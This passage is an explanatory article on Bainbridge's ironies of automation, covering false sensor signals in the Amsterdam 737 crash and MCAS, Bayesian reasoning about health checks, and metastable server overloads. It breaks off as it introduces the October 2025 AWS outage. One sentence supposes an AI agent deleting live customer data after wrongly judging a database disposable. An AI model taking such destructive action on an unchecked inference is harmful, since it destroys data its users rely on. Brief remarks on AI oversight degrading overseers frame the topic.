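# Ironies of automation: how automation that acts on unchecked signals weakens operators and worsens failures

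## Bainbridge's argument and the parts of an automated system

The ironies of automation are problems that appear when engineers hand a task to a machine and keep a person nearby in case the machine fails. The name comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the British cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She mainly argues that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder, because the person stays responsible for the rare, difficult moments but loses the daily practice that would have prepared them. Automation is any machine or program that does a task a person did or could do. Examples include an autopilot and an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools and reading their results. The operator is the person responsible for the running system, such as a pilot, a control-room worker or an engineer on call.

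Bainbridge worked in the psychology department of University College London and had studied the people who control industrial processes since the late 1960s. She first presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden in 1982, and it fills five pages of the engineering journal *Automatica*. Most of it concerns process plants, where operators watch and adjust things like temperature and flow from a control room. There, automation may handle normal running and shut-down while people still handle start-up and anything abnormal. Other examples come from aircraft flight decks. Barry Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, wrote a 2017 retrospective also titled *Ironies of Automation*. In his view, the paper's timing mattered because, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station, managers, designers and regulators were calling to eliminate human error by removing human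 operators.

Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the "direct opposite of what might be expected", and a paradox as a statement that seems absurd but may be well founded. The irony she found in automation is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its operator. The paradox is that automating a process gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. Hollnagel and Dekker say in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024) that they adopt her definition, but they narrow it to solutions that worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Her broader definition can also cover automation that makes a plant safer overall but leaves its operator less well prepared.

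### The argument in order

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient will want to remove them from the system. Bainbridge began by pointing out that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. She had no figures for this because people who had collected the data were reluctant to publish them. She wrote that the numbers were hard to interpret, since some kinds of error are more likely to be recorded than others and people may disagree about where an error began.

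The designer also cannot work out how to automate every task. The rest stay with the operator, who ends up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and perhaps little support in doing them.

The operator still has to monitor the automation and, if it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over. Manual takeover requires enough skill at the controls to steady the process and enough understanding to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge traced both to regularly running the process, which operators no longer do once it is automated. Manual skill fades without use, knowledge of how a process behaves grows through applying it and seeing the results, and operators build up a picture of the plant's current state by running it. Takeover also usually comes when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than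 average.

Calling a supervisor doesn't help if the supervisor hasn't practised either. Strauch cites the 2010 rupture of an oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan. Operators in a control centre in Edmonton misread the alarms for more than 17 hours, and the supervisors they called in accepted the wrong diagnosis.

People are poor at watching for very rare events, but Bainbridge thought monitoring an automated system posed a more serious difficulty. Owners install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. When designers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster than a person can, weighs more variables and applies finer criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the designers used a computer because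 human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, human judgement is a questionable standard for checking them, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible.

The job is also a bad one because it is very boring and very responsible, yet gives operators no chance to gain the abilities needed to handle that responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present through the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

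Bainbridge ends her argument with training. An operator who deals with alarms all day gets plenty of practice in thinking about the process, which a system that almost never needs help doesn't provide. "Perhaps the final irony", she wrote, is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge supported some uses of automation. She recommended that a system shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. For failures that run their course within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Her argument applies most directly to the cases in between, such as an aircraft in flight, which someone has to keep stable while working out what is wrong. Even there, she reported evidence in favor of automation.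 In work by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single thing better by hand, but overall performance in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot.

### Logic and evidence

If a designer automates everything he knows how to automate and the other tasks still need doing, it follows by logic alone that the operator's job is what is left over. Those tasks need not be hard, since a designer may leave a very simple task to a person because a machine for it would cost too much. Bainbridge called the leftover tasks "arbitrary" and wrote that automation *can* make the difficult parts of the job more difficult. The popular version of her argument, in which people always keep the hardest tasks, is a factual claim that someone would have to check plant by plant.

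The core argument is that taking over from automation requires skill and current knowledge of the process, which operators gain by controlling it. Automation stops them from controlling it, so they lack both when they have to take over. This inference is valid, so any uncertainty is in the premises, which are matters of degree. They depend on how fast skills fade, whether some skills last, and whether a simulator can replace daily work. The time available also matters, because an operator who needs two minutes to work out the state of the plant has little difficulty if the failure allows twenty.

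The point about monitoring is also partly logical. A person cannot recompute every decision of a much faster machine in real time. But checking a result is often easier than producing it. A pilot who could never do the autopilot's calculations can still see that the aircraft is flying 30 knots too fast. We need experiments and accident records to learn whether pilots still look after years in which the speed was right.

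The step about training also depends on the rare intervention being worth preparing for. If a system fails once in thirty years and does no harm, a large training budget would be a waste. The claim about designers' errors rested, in 1983, on unpublished data. Bainbridge's paper reports no new experiment. She drew on other people's studies of vigilance and of plant operators, and on her knowledge of the industry.

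Hollnagel and Dekker identify an assumption behind the designer's plan that Bainbridge did not address explicitly. They call it the substitution principle, the belief that one can put a new device into a system and get only the intended effects. In their view, this generally works only where the parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. An operator's skill does not meet that condition, because operators maintain it by doing the task, so taking the task away changes the operator as well as the machine.

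### From signal to takeover

Suppose a shop's website runs on ten servers, computers that each answer a share of the customers' requests. Every few seconds, a control program sends each server a small test request, called a health check, to see whether it can do its work. If a server fails three checks in a row, the program stops sending it requests and divides its work among the other nine. Engineers call it failover when work moves automatically from a component judged faulty to another.

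Like most automation, the program runs in a loop. It starts with a signal, a reading or inference that the automation uses to decide what to do. Here, the signal is the missing replies. After three misses, the program concludes that the server is dead (the decision) and takes it out of service (the action). An on-call engineer monitors the loop and takes over if it goes wrong.

The program can remove a server only because it holds operational credentials, which are the keys, tokens or roles that let their holder change or delete live systems. Without them it could only recommend the removal, but because it has them, it removes the server before anyone has read the message.

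This arrangement works well on most nights. When a server's disk fills up at three in the morning and the server stops replying, the program removes it without waking the engineer.

On another night the servers are healthy and the fault is in the network link that carries the test requests. The program receives the same signal, no reply. It removes one working server after another, perhaps all ten, and a fault that customers would never have noticed shuts down the shop. The missing replies are an unvalidated signal, meaning one that automation acts on without checking that it is current, plausible, independently confirmed and about the right object. Even a simple rule that ten servers rarely die in the same minute would make the missing replies look suspicious.

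The engineer now wakes to the problems Bainbridge described in the control room. Her screen shows ten dead servers because it takes its data from the same health checks. She has not put a server back into service by hand for two years, because the program does that. If she restores one without first switching the program off, the program will remove it again.

### Where the two problems meet

Bainbridge wrote mainly about the engineer's role and less about the automation's own mistakes. She asked, though, who would notice when an alarm system stopped working, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Engineers learned most of what they know about a related problem, how a machine comes to act decisively on a bad signal, from later investigations of accidents and computer outages.

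Strauch helped investigate an accident aboard the cruise ship *Crown Princess* in which both problems occurred. The captain and the staff captain engaged a navigation system that steers the ship along a planned course, but they entered a sea state that did not match the actual conditions. The system steered according to that setting, and the ship began to wander. Alarms sounded because the ship had reached its turn limit. To silence the alarms, the captains raised the steering limit, which let the rudder swing further and made the wandering worse. About 17 minutes after engaging the system, they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge.

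The second mate did not know about the settings. When the turns grew, he disconnected the automation and steered by hand, as operators learn to do. His corrections caused larger and larger swings until the ship heeled to 24 degrees. The captains ran back and steadied it, but by then 298 of the 4,454 people aboard had been injured. The false input had made a takeover necessary, and the person who took over knew the least of anyone on the bridge about what the automation was doing.

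Either problem can occur without the other. Strauch compared three airliner accidents in which the crew failed to monitor their airspeed on the approach to landing. At New York in 1984 and at Amsterdam in 2009, the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to hold a chosen speed, malfunctioned. The crew at Amsterdam had selected 144 knots, but the speed fell to 107, too slow to stay in the air, and nine people died. At San Francisco in 2013, the autothrottle worked as designed. It stopped controlling the speed after a pilot reduced thrust by hand, and the crew did not know it could do this. The crews made the same mistake whether or not the autothrottle was faulty, so more reliable equipment alone would not have prevented it. In the case of the ten servers, a more attentive engineer would not help, because the damage is complete before anyone could type a command.

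Cases like these show that the failures happen and roughly how, but not how often, because investigators write reports about accidents and seldom about takeovers that go smoothly. Strauch also picked his cases to illustrate Bainbridge's sentences, so their good fit is less surprising than it looks.

### Later verdicts on the ironies

The paper's readership has kept growing. Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by November 2016, compared with 564 for a well-known 1980 paper by Wiener and Curry that raised many of the same worries, but only about flight decks.

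Two retrospectives asked whether engineers had resolved the ironies, and both concluded that they had not. In *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed case studies from three domains that depend on complex technology. They found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that "the ironies are still there". They added a new one from cloud computing, which means renting computers over a network. Computing had become so cheap that developers could bypass their company's procedures, which could make the systems they built less dependable. They say that they could not determine how widespread the problems were because they relied on published or reported cases.

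Strauch reached the same conclusion five years later. He argued that because no developer can credibly promise a system free of unforeseen faults, regulators, companies and the public will keep demanding that a person stand by, and that person will have the problems Bainbridge described. He doubted that anyone would resolve them soon.

In the same article, though, Strauch reported that accidents had become rarer. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. When he wrote, the country's last fatal commercial jet accident had been at San Francisco in 2013, and the fatal airline accident before that, in 2009, had involved a turboprop. Chemical refineries and nuclear power stations had improved as well. He acknowledged that this could be due to chance, but thought it more likely that better equipment and procedures, closer oversight and improved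 training had made operations safer.

The two findings are compatible. Bainbridge predicts that operators will have trouble with the cases that reach them, but she does not predict how many will. Automation that prevents ninety-nine of a hundred failures does a great deal of good, even if it leaves the crew badly prepared for the last one. The fall in accidents therefore does not refute her argument, but it does count heavily against using that argument as a reason to automate less across the board.

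Researchers now apply Bainbridge's argument to artificial intelligence. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) treats her warnings as still pertinent and adds five ironies specific to AI, including that people have difficulty understanding such systems and that the systems' limits are opaque. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarizes the argument as "Oversight degrades the overseer". That is a stronger claim than Bainbridge's, since she wrote mostly about what can and may happen, and her operators supervised furnaces and aircraft. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also starts from her paper but is more careful about what has been measured. A user may keep prompting an agent and approving its actions while paying only superficial attention, and researchers know less about how the quality of that oversight changes as the work goes on.

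## How automation comes to act on a false signal

The shop's control program followed its rule correctly on both nights, but missing replies meant a dead server only on the first night. Checking whether a signal is current, plausible and independently confirmed, and what it covers, would catch most mistakes of this kind.

### Four checks on a signal

A signal that is true when a sensor records it can be false by the time a machine acts on it. A heating controller that reads its thermometer once an hour may keep heating a room after the sun has warmed it. In the October 2025 outage at the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program that was running late relied on a check that was by then out of date. How recent a signal must be depends on how fast what it measures can change. A minute-old reading is recent enough for the level of a reservoir, but not for the speed of an aircraft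 about to land.

A plausibility check tests whether a signal's reading could be true. If a fuel gauge drops from full to empty in one second, the gauge is probably broken. The check can be as simple as a permitted range or a limit on how fast a value may change. It catches large errors but misses small ones. For example, a thermometer that always reads three degrees high still shows plausible temperatures.

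To confirm a signal independently, automation needs a second source that would not go wrong for the same reason. A heat detector can confirm a smoke detector's alarm, because steam from a shower may set off the smoke detector but not the heat detector. Reading the same smoke detector three times confirms very little. The shop's three health checks guarded against a single lost message, but all three travelled over the same network link.

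A signal can also be accurate but describe something other than what the automation acts on, which is a failure of scope. Suppose a cleanup program has a correct list of the unused disks on a company's test system. If someone runs it on the live system, where disks in daily use have the same names, it deletes customers' data. An AI agent can do the same damage if its signal is a mistaken inference that a live database is a disposable copy.

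### What a failed check is worth

Even a good check can be wrong most of the times it reports a fault. Suppose 0.1% of servers are faulty, and a health check flags 99% of the faulty servers and 1% of the healthy ones. In a million servers, it flags 990 of the 1,000 faulty ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 healthy ones. Only 990 of the 10,980 flagged servers, or about 9%, are actually faulty.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

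P(faulty, given a failed check) = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of servers that are faulty, d is the share of faulty servers that fail the check, and f is the share of healthy servers that fail it. The result is low because there are 999 healthy servers for every faulty one, so a small error rate among the healthy servers produces more failed checks than the faulty servers do.

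A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both checks then flag a faulty server with probability d² and a healthy one with probability f², which is one in ten thousand. With these values in the formula, the chance that a server flagged by both checks is really faulty rises to about 91%.

Now suppose the two checks share a component, such as a network link, and a fault in it makes both fail 0.1% of the time. This is a common-cause error, one fault that makes several seemingly independent signals wrong at once. If c is the probability of the shared fault, d² becomes c + (1 − c) × d², and f² becomes c + (1 − c) × f². The chance that two failed checks mean a faulty server drops to about 47%.

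| Rule for flagging a server | Faulty servers flagged, per million | Healthy servers flagged, per million | Chance that a flagged server is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed check | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two failed checks, independent | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Two failed checks, shared fault 0.1% of the time | 980 | 1,099 | 47% |
| Three failed checks, independent | 970 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Three failed checks, shared fault 0.1% of the time | 970 | 1,000 | 49% |

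A third check makes a false alarm almost impossible if all three are independent, but it adds just two percentage points if they share the link. No number of further checks on that link can raise the figure above about 50%. Extra checks reduce the errors that each check makes separately, which are already rare by then, but they can't correct a shared fault because a broken link makes every check that relies on it fail.

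A second check helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. The shop could send its second test over another network, or see whether customers are still completing orders. It could also check whether the servers all stopped replying at once. If servers broke independently, the chance of all ten being faulty at the same moment would be one in 10^30, so when all ten stop replying, something they share has almost certainly failed. The shared cause might be a bad software update that really did break every server, but even then, taking all ten out of service would not bring the shop back.

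These rates are invented, and in practice c is the hardest to estimate. Engineers can measure how often a single check errs by running it many times, but a shared fault that occurs once in a thousand trials may not appear in testing. People who believe their two checks are independent also have little reason to look for a shared fault.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul was approaching Amsterdam with the autopilot steering and the autothrottle controlling the engines. This is the fatal approach from Strauch's comparison. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

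The 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which calculate height from the time a radio signal takes to reach the ground and return. When the aircraft was at 2,000 feet, the left altimeter read −8 feet, while the right one was correct.

The left altimeter read −8 feet while the aircraft was in flight, which is impossible. The altimeter reads zero when the main wheels touch the runway, and valid readings with the nose wheel down run only from −2 to −6 feet. But the designers had allowed a range that included −8, so the altimeter's computer labelled the reading "normal", meaning usable. The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left one's computer marked its reading as a failure. The only validation therefore came from the equipment that produced the false reading, and its computer passed its self-test after the crash.

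The autothrottle's "retard flare" mode reduces the engines to idle just before touchdown. It engages below 27 feet if the flaps are extended far enough and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to one. The false height reading had already met the height condition. When the crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute, they met the last condition, and the thrust levers moved to idle.

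The right-hand autopilot was in use. It had the correct height and kept following the radio beam that marks the descent path to the runway. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose further and further to stay on the path. Bainbridge had described this hazard in 1983, writing that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so no trend is visible until the process is beyond control. She concluded that automation should also monitor the variables it controls for unusual movement.

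Idle thrust did not look wrong to the crew at first. Air traffic control had lined them up with the runway while they were still above the descent path, so they had to slow down and descend at the same time. According to Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), which the Board commissioned, for the first 70 seconds the automation behaved exactly as they would have expected. Their displays showed RETARD, which also appears in an ordinary descent mode. After that mode, the autothrottle normally goes back to protecting the speed.

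The pilots knew that something was wrong with an altimeter. The captain's display showed −8 feet while the first officer's showed the true height. A false landing-gear warning had sounded four times, the captain had remarked on the radio altimeter, and a third pilot observing the flight mentioned the fault during the approach. But no flag or warning light marked the reading as bad, and nothing in the cockpit connected it with the engines. Dekker argues that Boeing's manuals and training gave pilots reason to believe that using the right-hand autopilot protected them from a bad left altimeter. The manuals did not disclose that the autothrottle used the left altimeter whichever autopilot was flying.

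The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet, while the crew were reading the landing checklist. At 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash. Twenty-four seconds after the speed fell below 144 knots, at about 460 feet, the control columns began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to stall, or lose their lift. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, still on and in its landing mode, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew did not select full thrust until nine seconds after the warning began, when the aircraft had already stalled too low to recover.

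The Board faulted the crew as well as the equipment. The crew had not watched the speed, and under their airline's rules they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because their preparations were unfinished. Dekker objected to advice that pilots should trust the machine less and "stare harder at it", partly because a single fault could still start the same sequence. He is right about that, because although a more watchful crew might have saved this flight, the autothrottle would still have acted on the next bad reading.

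A comparison of the two altimeters would have shown a difference of about 2,000 feet when the mode engaged. From 2006, some new 737s had software that made this comparison and allowed the landing mode only if the two heights agreed to within 20 feet. In the Board's tests, even that software did not always prevent the unwanted mode.

Both altimeters could also be wrong together. Investigators never established why the left one read −8 feet. Its manufacturer suggested that the signal could have leaked straight from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one without reaching the ground, and that snow or ice, together with corrosion, might contribute to this. All four antennas sit in a line under the fuselage. If ice affected both pairs in the same way, both altimeters could read −8 feet, and comparing them would make the false reading appear correct.

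### MCAS and the single angle-of-attack sensor

A more widely known case involves the Boeing 737 MAX, a later version of the same airliner. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard.

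In both, the automation was the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It pushes the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is too high. It does this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Too high an angle can cause a stall, so lowering the nose is then the right response. If the angle is actually normal, the same movement sends the aircraft towards the ground.

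The Lion Air aircraft had a misaligned replacement angle-of-attack sensor. This sensor was the only source of data for MCAS, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT. MCAS also relied on one sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft, and damage to that sensor made its reading much higher than the real angle, according to Flightradar24's summary of the investigation.

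The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the aircraft, and Fear of Landing's *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302* (2023) describes them as independent. Comparing them would have shown that they disagreed. A plausibility check would have been weaker protection on the Lion Air flight, because a misaligned sensor is off by a steady amount and can give wrong readings that are still possible values. On the Ethiopian flight, airspeed and altitude readings from the left side also began to differ from those on the right one minute after take-off, according to Ethiopian investigators quoted by The Independent.

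MCAS acted more than once on the same faulty sensor. *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an accident summary from the aviation-safety library SKYbrary, lists four nose-down movements that the Ethiopian crew did not command. The crew could not recover from the last. The fourth movement was no better supported than the first, because repeated high readings from one faulty sensor are not independent evidence.

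The crews could feel the nose going down and see that some instruments disagreed. On the Ethiopian flight, the left control column began to shake just after take-off and kept shaking, which warned of a stall although the aircraft was not stalling. The Lion Air crew's manuals gave no guidance on MCAS, and the alert that should tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree was not enabled. The guidance and the alert might have explained what was happening, and the lack of both is among the contributing factors that World of Aviation (2019) reproduced from the Indonesian findings. Boeing had in effect built a comparison of the two sensors without connecting it to MCAS or, on the Lion Air aircraft, to the pilots.

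Pilots could still stop MCAS. The same Lion Air aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight, and that crew used switches to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor (Bellamy, 2019). They landed safely, but their defect report was incomplete and nobody corrected the fault before the next flight.

Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crews' actions. Ethiopian investigators blamed Boeing alone in their final report (AviationPros, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, 2023). BEA (2023), the French accident investigation agency, agreed about the part MCAS played but wanted an analysis of what the crew did between the sensor's failure and the first MCAS movement. NTSB (2023), its American counterpart, also thought the report covered human performance too little. The dispute bears on how far a manufacturer may count on pilots to rescue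 an aircraft from its automation, but it doesn't affect the case for comparing the sensors. The agencies had only an incomplete analysis of the crew's actions on which to base their arguments.

After the accidents, Boeing changed the software so that MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes further than pilots can overcome with the control column. The last two changes matter because both sensors can be wrong together. MCAS will still act in that case, but only once, and the crew can overcome it.

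Comparing two sensors can reveal that they disagree, but not which one is correct. When they disagree, the redesigned MCAS does nothing, which is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without it. Other automation cannot stop working as safely. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the automation rejected inconsistent airspeed readings and handed the aircraft over to the crew, who then lost control of it.

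### Why designers leave the checks out

Both aircraft already carried a second sensor, and the Dutch investigation partly explains why nobody used it on the 737-800. In 2004, Boeing's safety board reviewed two cases in which false heights of −7 and −8 feet had put the autothrottle into its landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, the company concluded that this was not a safety problem. It judged that such an event was very unlikely below 500 feet and that pilots had enough warnings to step in and land safely.

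Boeing relied on pilots to validate the signal. That can be reasonable, and the crews in those cases had evidently coped. But it assumes that pilots will notice a false signal in time, which Bainbridge doubted, and it makes the automation's safety depend on what a particular crew is doing at that moment.

The reports Boeing received also made the problem look small. In 2008, airlines reported two unwanted activations of the landing mode in almost 8 million flight hours. The crashed aircraft's data recorder had logged 148 false heights from the altimeters over 1,143 flights in ten months, but pilots had written up only a few. In two earlier incidents on the same aircraft, the landing mode had engaged by mistake, but the crews did not report it because the fault had not recurred on the way home or could not be reproduced on the ground. A company needs to know how often a signal is wrong to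 decide whether a check is worth adding, but operators file few reports when the automation's errors usually do no harm.

Checking one sensor against another can be difficult or expensive. The 737's comparison software ran only on one manufacturer's autothrottle, so about 1,200 older aircraft with another make, including the one that crashed, could not use it. No aviation authority required it even on aircraft that could run it. Where there isn't already a second sensor, adding one means more weight, wiring and maintenance as well as the purchase price. For a cheap pump or a small website, a designer may reasonably decide that an occasional false action costs less than the check.

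Checking also takes time. A control program that waits for a second test leaves a faulty server handling customer requests for a few more seconds. Even a brief delay can allow the damage the automation is meant to prevent when a chemical reactor is overheating uncontrollably or an electrical circuit has shorted.

The most serious objection to requiring extra conditions is that each one can block a correct action. In the example of a million servers, acting on one failed check misses 10 of the 1,000 faulty machines and removes 9,990 healthy ones. Requiring two independent failures cuts the healthy servers removed to about 100 but misses 20 faulty ones. A designer who cannot tolerate missed faults could act when *either* check fails, which would almost never miss a faulty server but would remove nearly 20,000 healthy ones. Better sensors reduce both kinds of mistake, but with the sensors fixed,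 the designer has to choose which kind to make more often.

After the Amsterdam crash, the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing whether pilots should stop using the associated autopilot or autothrottle when a radio altimeter failed in flight. A manual already required this if the fault was known before departure. Boeing replied that this would needlessly remove functions from the aircraft, since the second altimeter system exists to take over from the first. It added that a checklist must begin with a failure pilots can recognise, and this one produced no alert. The reply is sound when an altimeter fails in an obvious way, but much weaker when it reports −8 feet as a normal reading, because the second system then never takes over.

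### When to act on an uncertain signal

Whether it is better to act on a signal or ignore it depends on the probability P that the signal is true, the loss F from acting on a false signal, and the loss M from ignoring a true one. Acting leads to a smaller loss on average when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F.

A program can be right to act on a signal that is probably false. After one failed health check, the probability P that the server is faulty is 9%, so removing it makes sense if leaving a faulty server in service would do more than about ten times as much harm as removing a healthy one. This is often the case, because a faulty server can spoil every order it receives, while customers may not notice the loss of a healthy one when nine others share the work.

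The same reasoning counts against removing servers as the removals add up. Removing a second or third healthy server does more harm than removing the first, because fewer are left to carry the load, and removing the tenth shuts down the shop. Each additional silent server also makes a shared fault more likely and separate breakdowns less likely. F therefore rises while P falls, but the program applies the same rule to the tenth server as to the first.

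For the autothrottle, F was enormous and M was small. A pilot can pull the levers back by hand if the engines fail to go to idle just before touchdown, but the aircraft may crash if the engines go to idle by mistake several hundred feet up and stay there. The autothrottle should therefore act only on very strong evidence of the aircraft's height. Boeing seems to have made a similar judgement about the MAX when it changed MCAS to make no nose-down movement if the sensors disagree.

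At the other extreme, some emergencies leave no time to confirm anything. Bainbridge's example was a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, where a failure can develop within a few seconds and without warning. Having controlled the plant all day would not help an operator respond, because nothing in its earlier behaviour would have pointed to the failure. Waiting for a person to confirm the signal amounts to ignoring it. If a false shutdown loses a day's electricity and a missed one could damage the reactor, the automation should shut the reactor down even when the signal is more likely false than true.

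But Bainbridge wanted the automatic response to be *reliable*, so the need for speed doesn't justify skipping validation. Engineers have to build validation in beforehand, with separate sensors that fail for different reasons and logic that continuously compares their readings, so that no one has to start checking when the alarm sounds.

Bainbridge considered manual shutdown good enough when a process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. In such cases, there is little reason to act at once on a doubtful signal. The approach to Amsterdam did not allow several minutes, but the autothrottle held the engines at idle for more than a minute before the stall warning. That was enough time for a computer to compare two altimeter readings, which takes a fraction of a second.

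## How automatic responses make an outage worse

The autothrottle at Amsterdam did great harm by acting on one bad altimeter reading, but pulling back the thrust levers did not make the altimeter's readings any worse. When automation removes a few healthy servers because of false signals, however, the servers that share their work get more to do, and the overload can make many of them fail their next health checks.

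### Three wrong removals

Suppose each of the shop's ten servers can answer 100 requests a second, and customers send 800 a second, so each server gets 80. All ten are working properly, but a fault in the network link makes three fail their health checks, and the control program takes them out of service. The other seven now get about 114 requests a second each, more than they can answer. Requests queue up, replies come late, and soon these servers fail their health checks too, this time because they are overloaded. If the program removes one of them, the remaining six get 133 requests a second each. Removing another raises that to 160, and the shop goes down.

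If N servers can each handle C requests a second and the total load is L, the group can lose up to N − L ÷ C servers without overloading the rest. Here that is 10 − 800 ÷ 100, or two. The program could wrongly remove two servers without much effect on customers, but removing a third starts the collapse. Late at night, when the load is 300 requests a second, it could remove seven. An engineer who tests the program then may well conclude that its mistakes are harmless.

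Better validation would have prevented the first three removals but not the later ones, because an overloaded server really is failing its customers, and a second check over a different network would confirm it. Comparing the loss from acting on a false signal with the loss from ignoring a true one assumes that acting on a true signal helps. That is true for a server with a broken disk, but removing an overloaded server sends its work to others that are also overloaded. Either problem can cause the same late reply to a health check.

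The shop would do much better if the program left the seven servers alone and each server promptly refused the requests it couldn't handle. The servers could then answer 700 of the 800 requests, and seven in eight customers would notice no problem.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Now suppose the program leaves the seven in service, but they accept every request. An engineer repairs the network link after a minute, and the three missing servers come back. The shop may not recover even though it can again handle 1,000 requests a second against a load of 800, because browsers and apps often send a request again when no reply arrives.

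Suppose each customer's browser waits one second for a reply and makes up to three attempts. With seven servers, the queue grows by 100 requests a second. After seven seconds it holds 700 requests, a full second's work, so a new request times out before a server gets to it, and the browser sends another. The servers can't detect that the browser has stopped waiting for the first reply, so they keep preparing replies nobody will receive. Every customer now makes three attempts, which raises the load from 800 requests a second to 2,400. Once the link is repaired and the three servers return, capacity rises to only 1,000 requests a second. Replies are still late and browsers keep retrying, so the overload continues even though all ten servers are healthy.

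To end the overload, the engineer has to reduce the load until the queue drains. Each customer generates three requests while replies are late, so she can admit at most 333 customers a second and must turn away almost 60% of them. Once the queue is empty, each customer needs only one request again, and she can admit everyone. If she had repaired the link after five seconds instead of a minute, the 500 waiting requests would have cleared in less than three seconds and the retries would never have started.

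This is a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues coined the term in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) after reviewing a decade of experience with very large systems. Haeberlen notes in *Modeling Metastability* (2025) that in an ordinary overload, the system recovers its normal output when the shock ends.

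*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) defines these terms more exactly. A system is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload. It is vulnerable if it can handle its normal load but a temporary overload could cause lasting failure. A trigger causes the temporary overload, and a sustaining effect, here the retries, keeps it going. The shop is stable below 333 requests a second and vulnerable from there up to 1,000. Huang and colleagues also found that vulnerability is a matter of degree, because whether the system recovers depends on the size and duration of the trigger.

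Bronson and colleagues observed that what makes an outage worse is often a feature that engineers added to make the system more efficient or reliable. Retries, for example, improve reliability by letting a request succeed even when the network loses a single message. In an efficiency example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer only 300 requests a second, but the system can support 3,000 because a cache, a store of ready-made answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives all 3,000, ten times what it can handle.

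Companies run their systems in the vulnerable state on purpose because it is cheaper. To be stable at 800 requests a second, the shop would need more than 24 servers instead of ten. Few shop owners would pay for the extra servers, which may not be worth the money.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and collected 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one case from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Engineers usually ended the failures by cutting the load directly, though some restarted servers to empty their queues. Where reports gave a duration, it was most often four to ten hours, but one failure at IBM lasted more than three days. Many reports left out details, so the researchers had to judge whether some of the failures were metastable. Their percentages are therefore rough, but at least four of 15 major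 AWS outages in a decade fit the pattern, which suggests that metastable failures are not rare among major outages.

Brooker (2021) praised the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge older names, such as "retry storm" and "death spiral". The common name, "metastable failure", is still useful because these failures look so different that an engineer who has seen one may not recognise the next, although cutting the load may cure both.

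Metastable failures are hard to predict. In 2021, Bronson and colleagues described building systems that withstand new metastable failures as an open problem. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues propose combining mathematical models of queues with simulations and emulated services to work out when a service is vulnerable. They demonstrate the method on an example much simpler than a live cloud region.

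### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in one database service disrupted much of AWS's Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. AWS published its own account in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025). Craig Howard, who works on the database, gave more detail in a conference talk that December, and Kazuya posted a machine-generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. All times below are US Pacific time.

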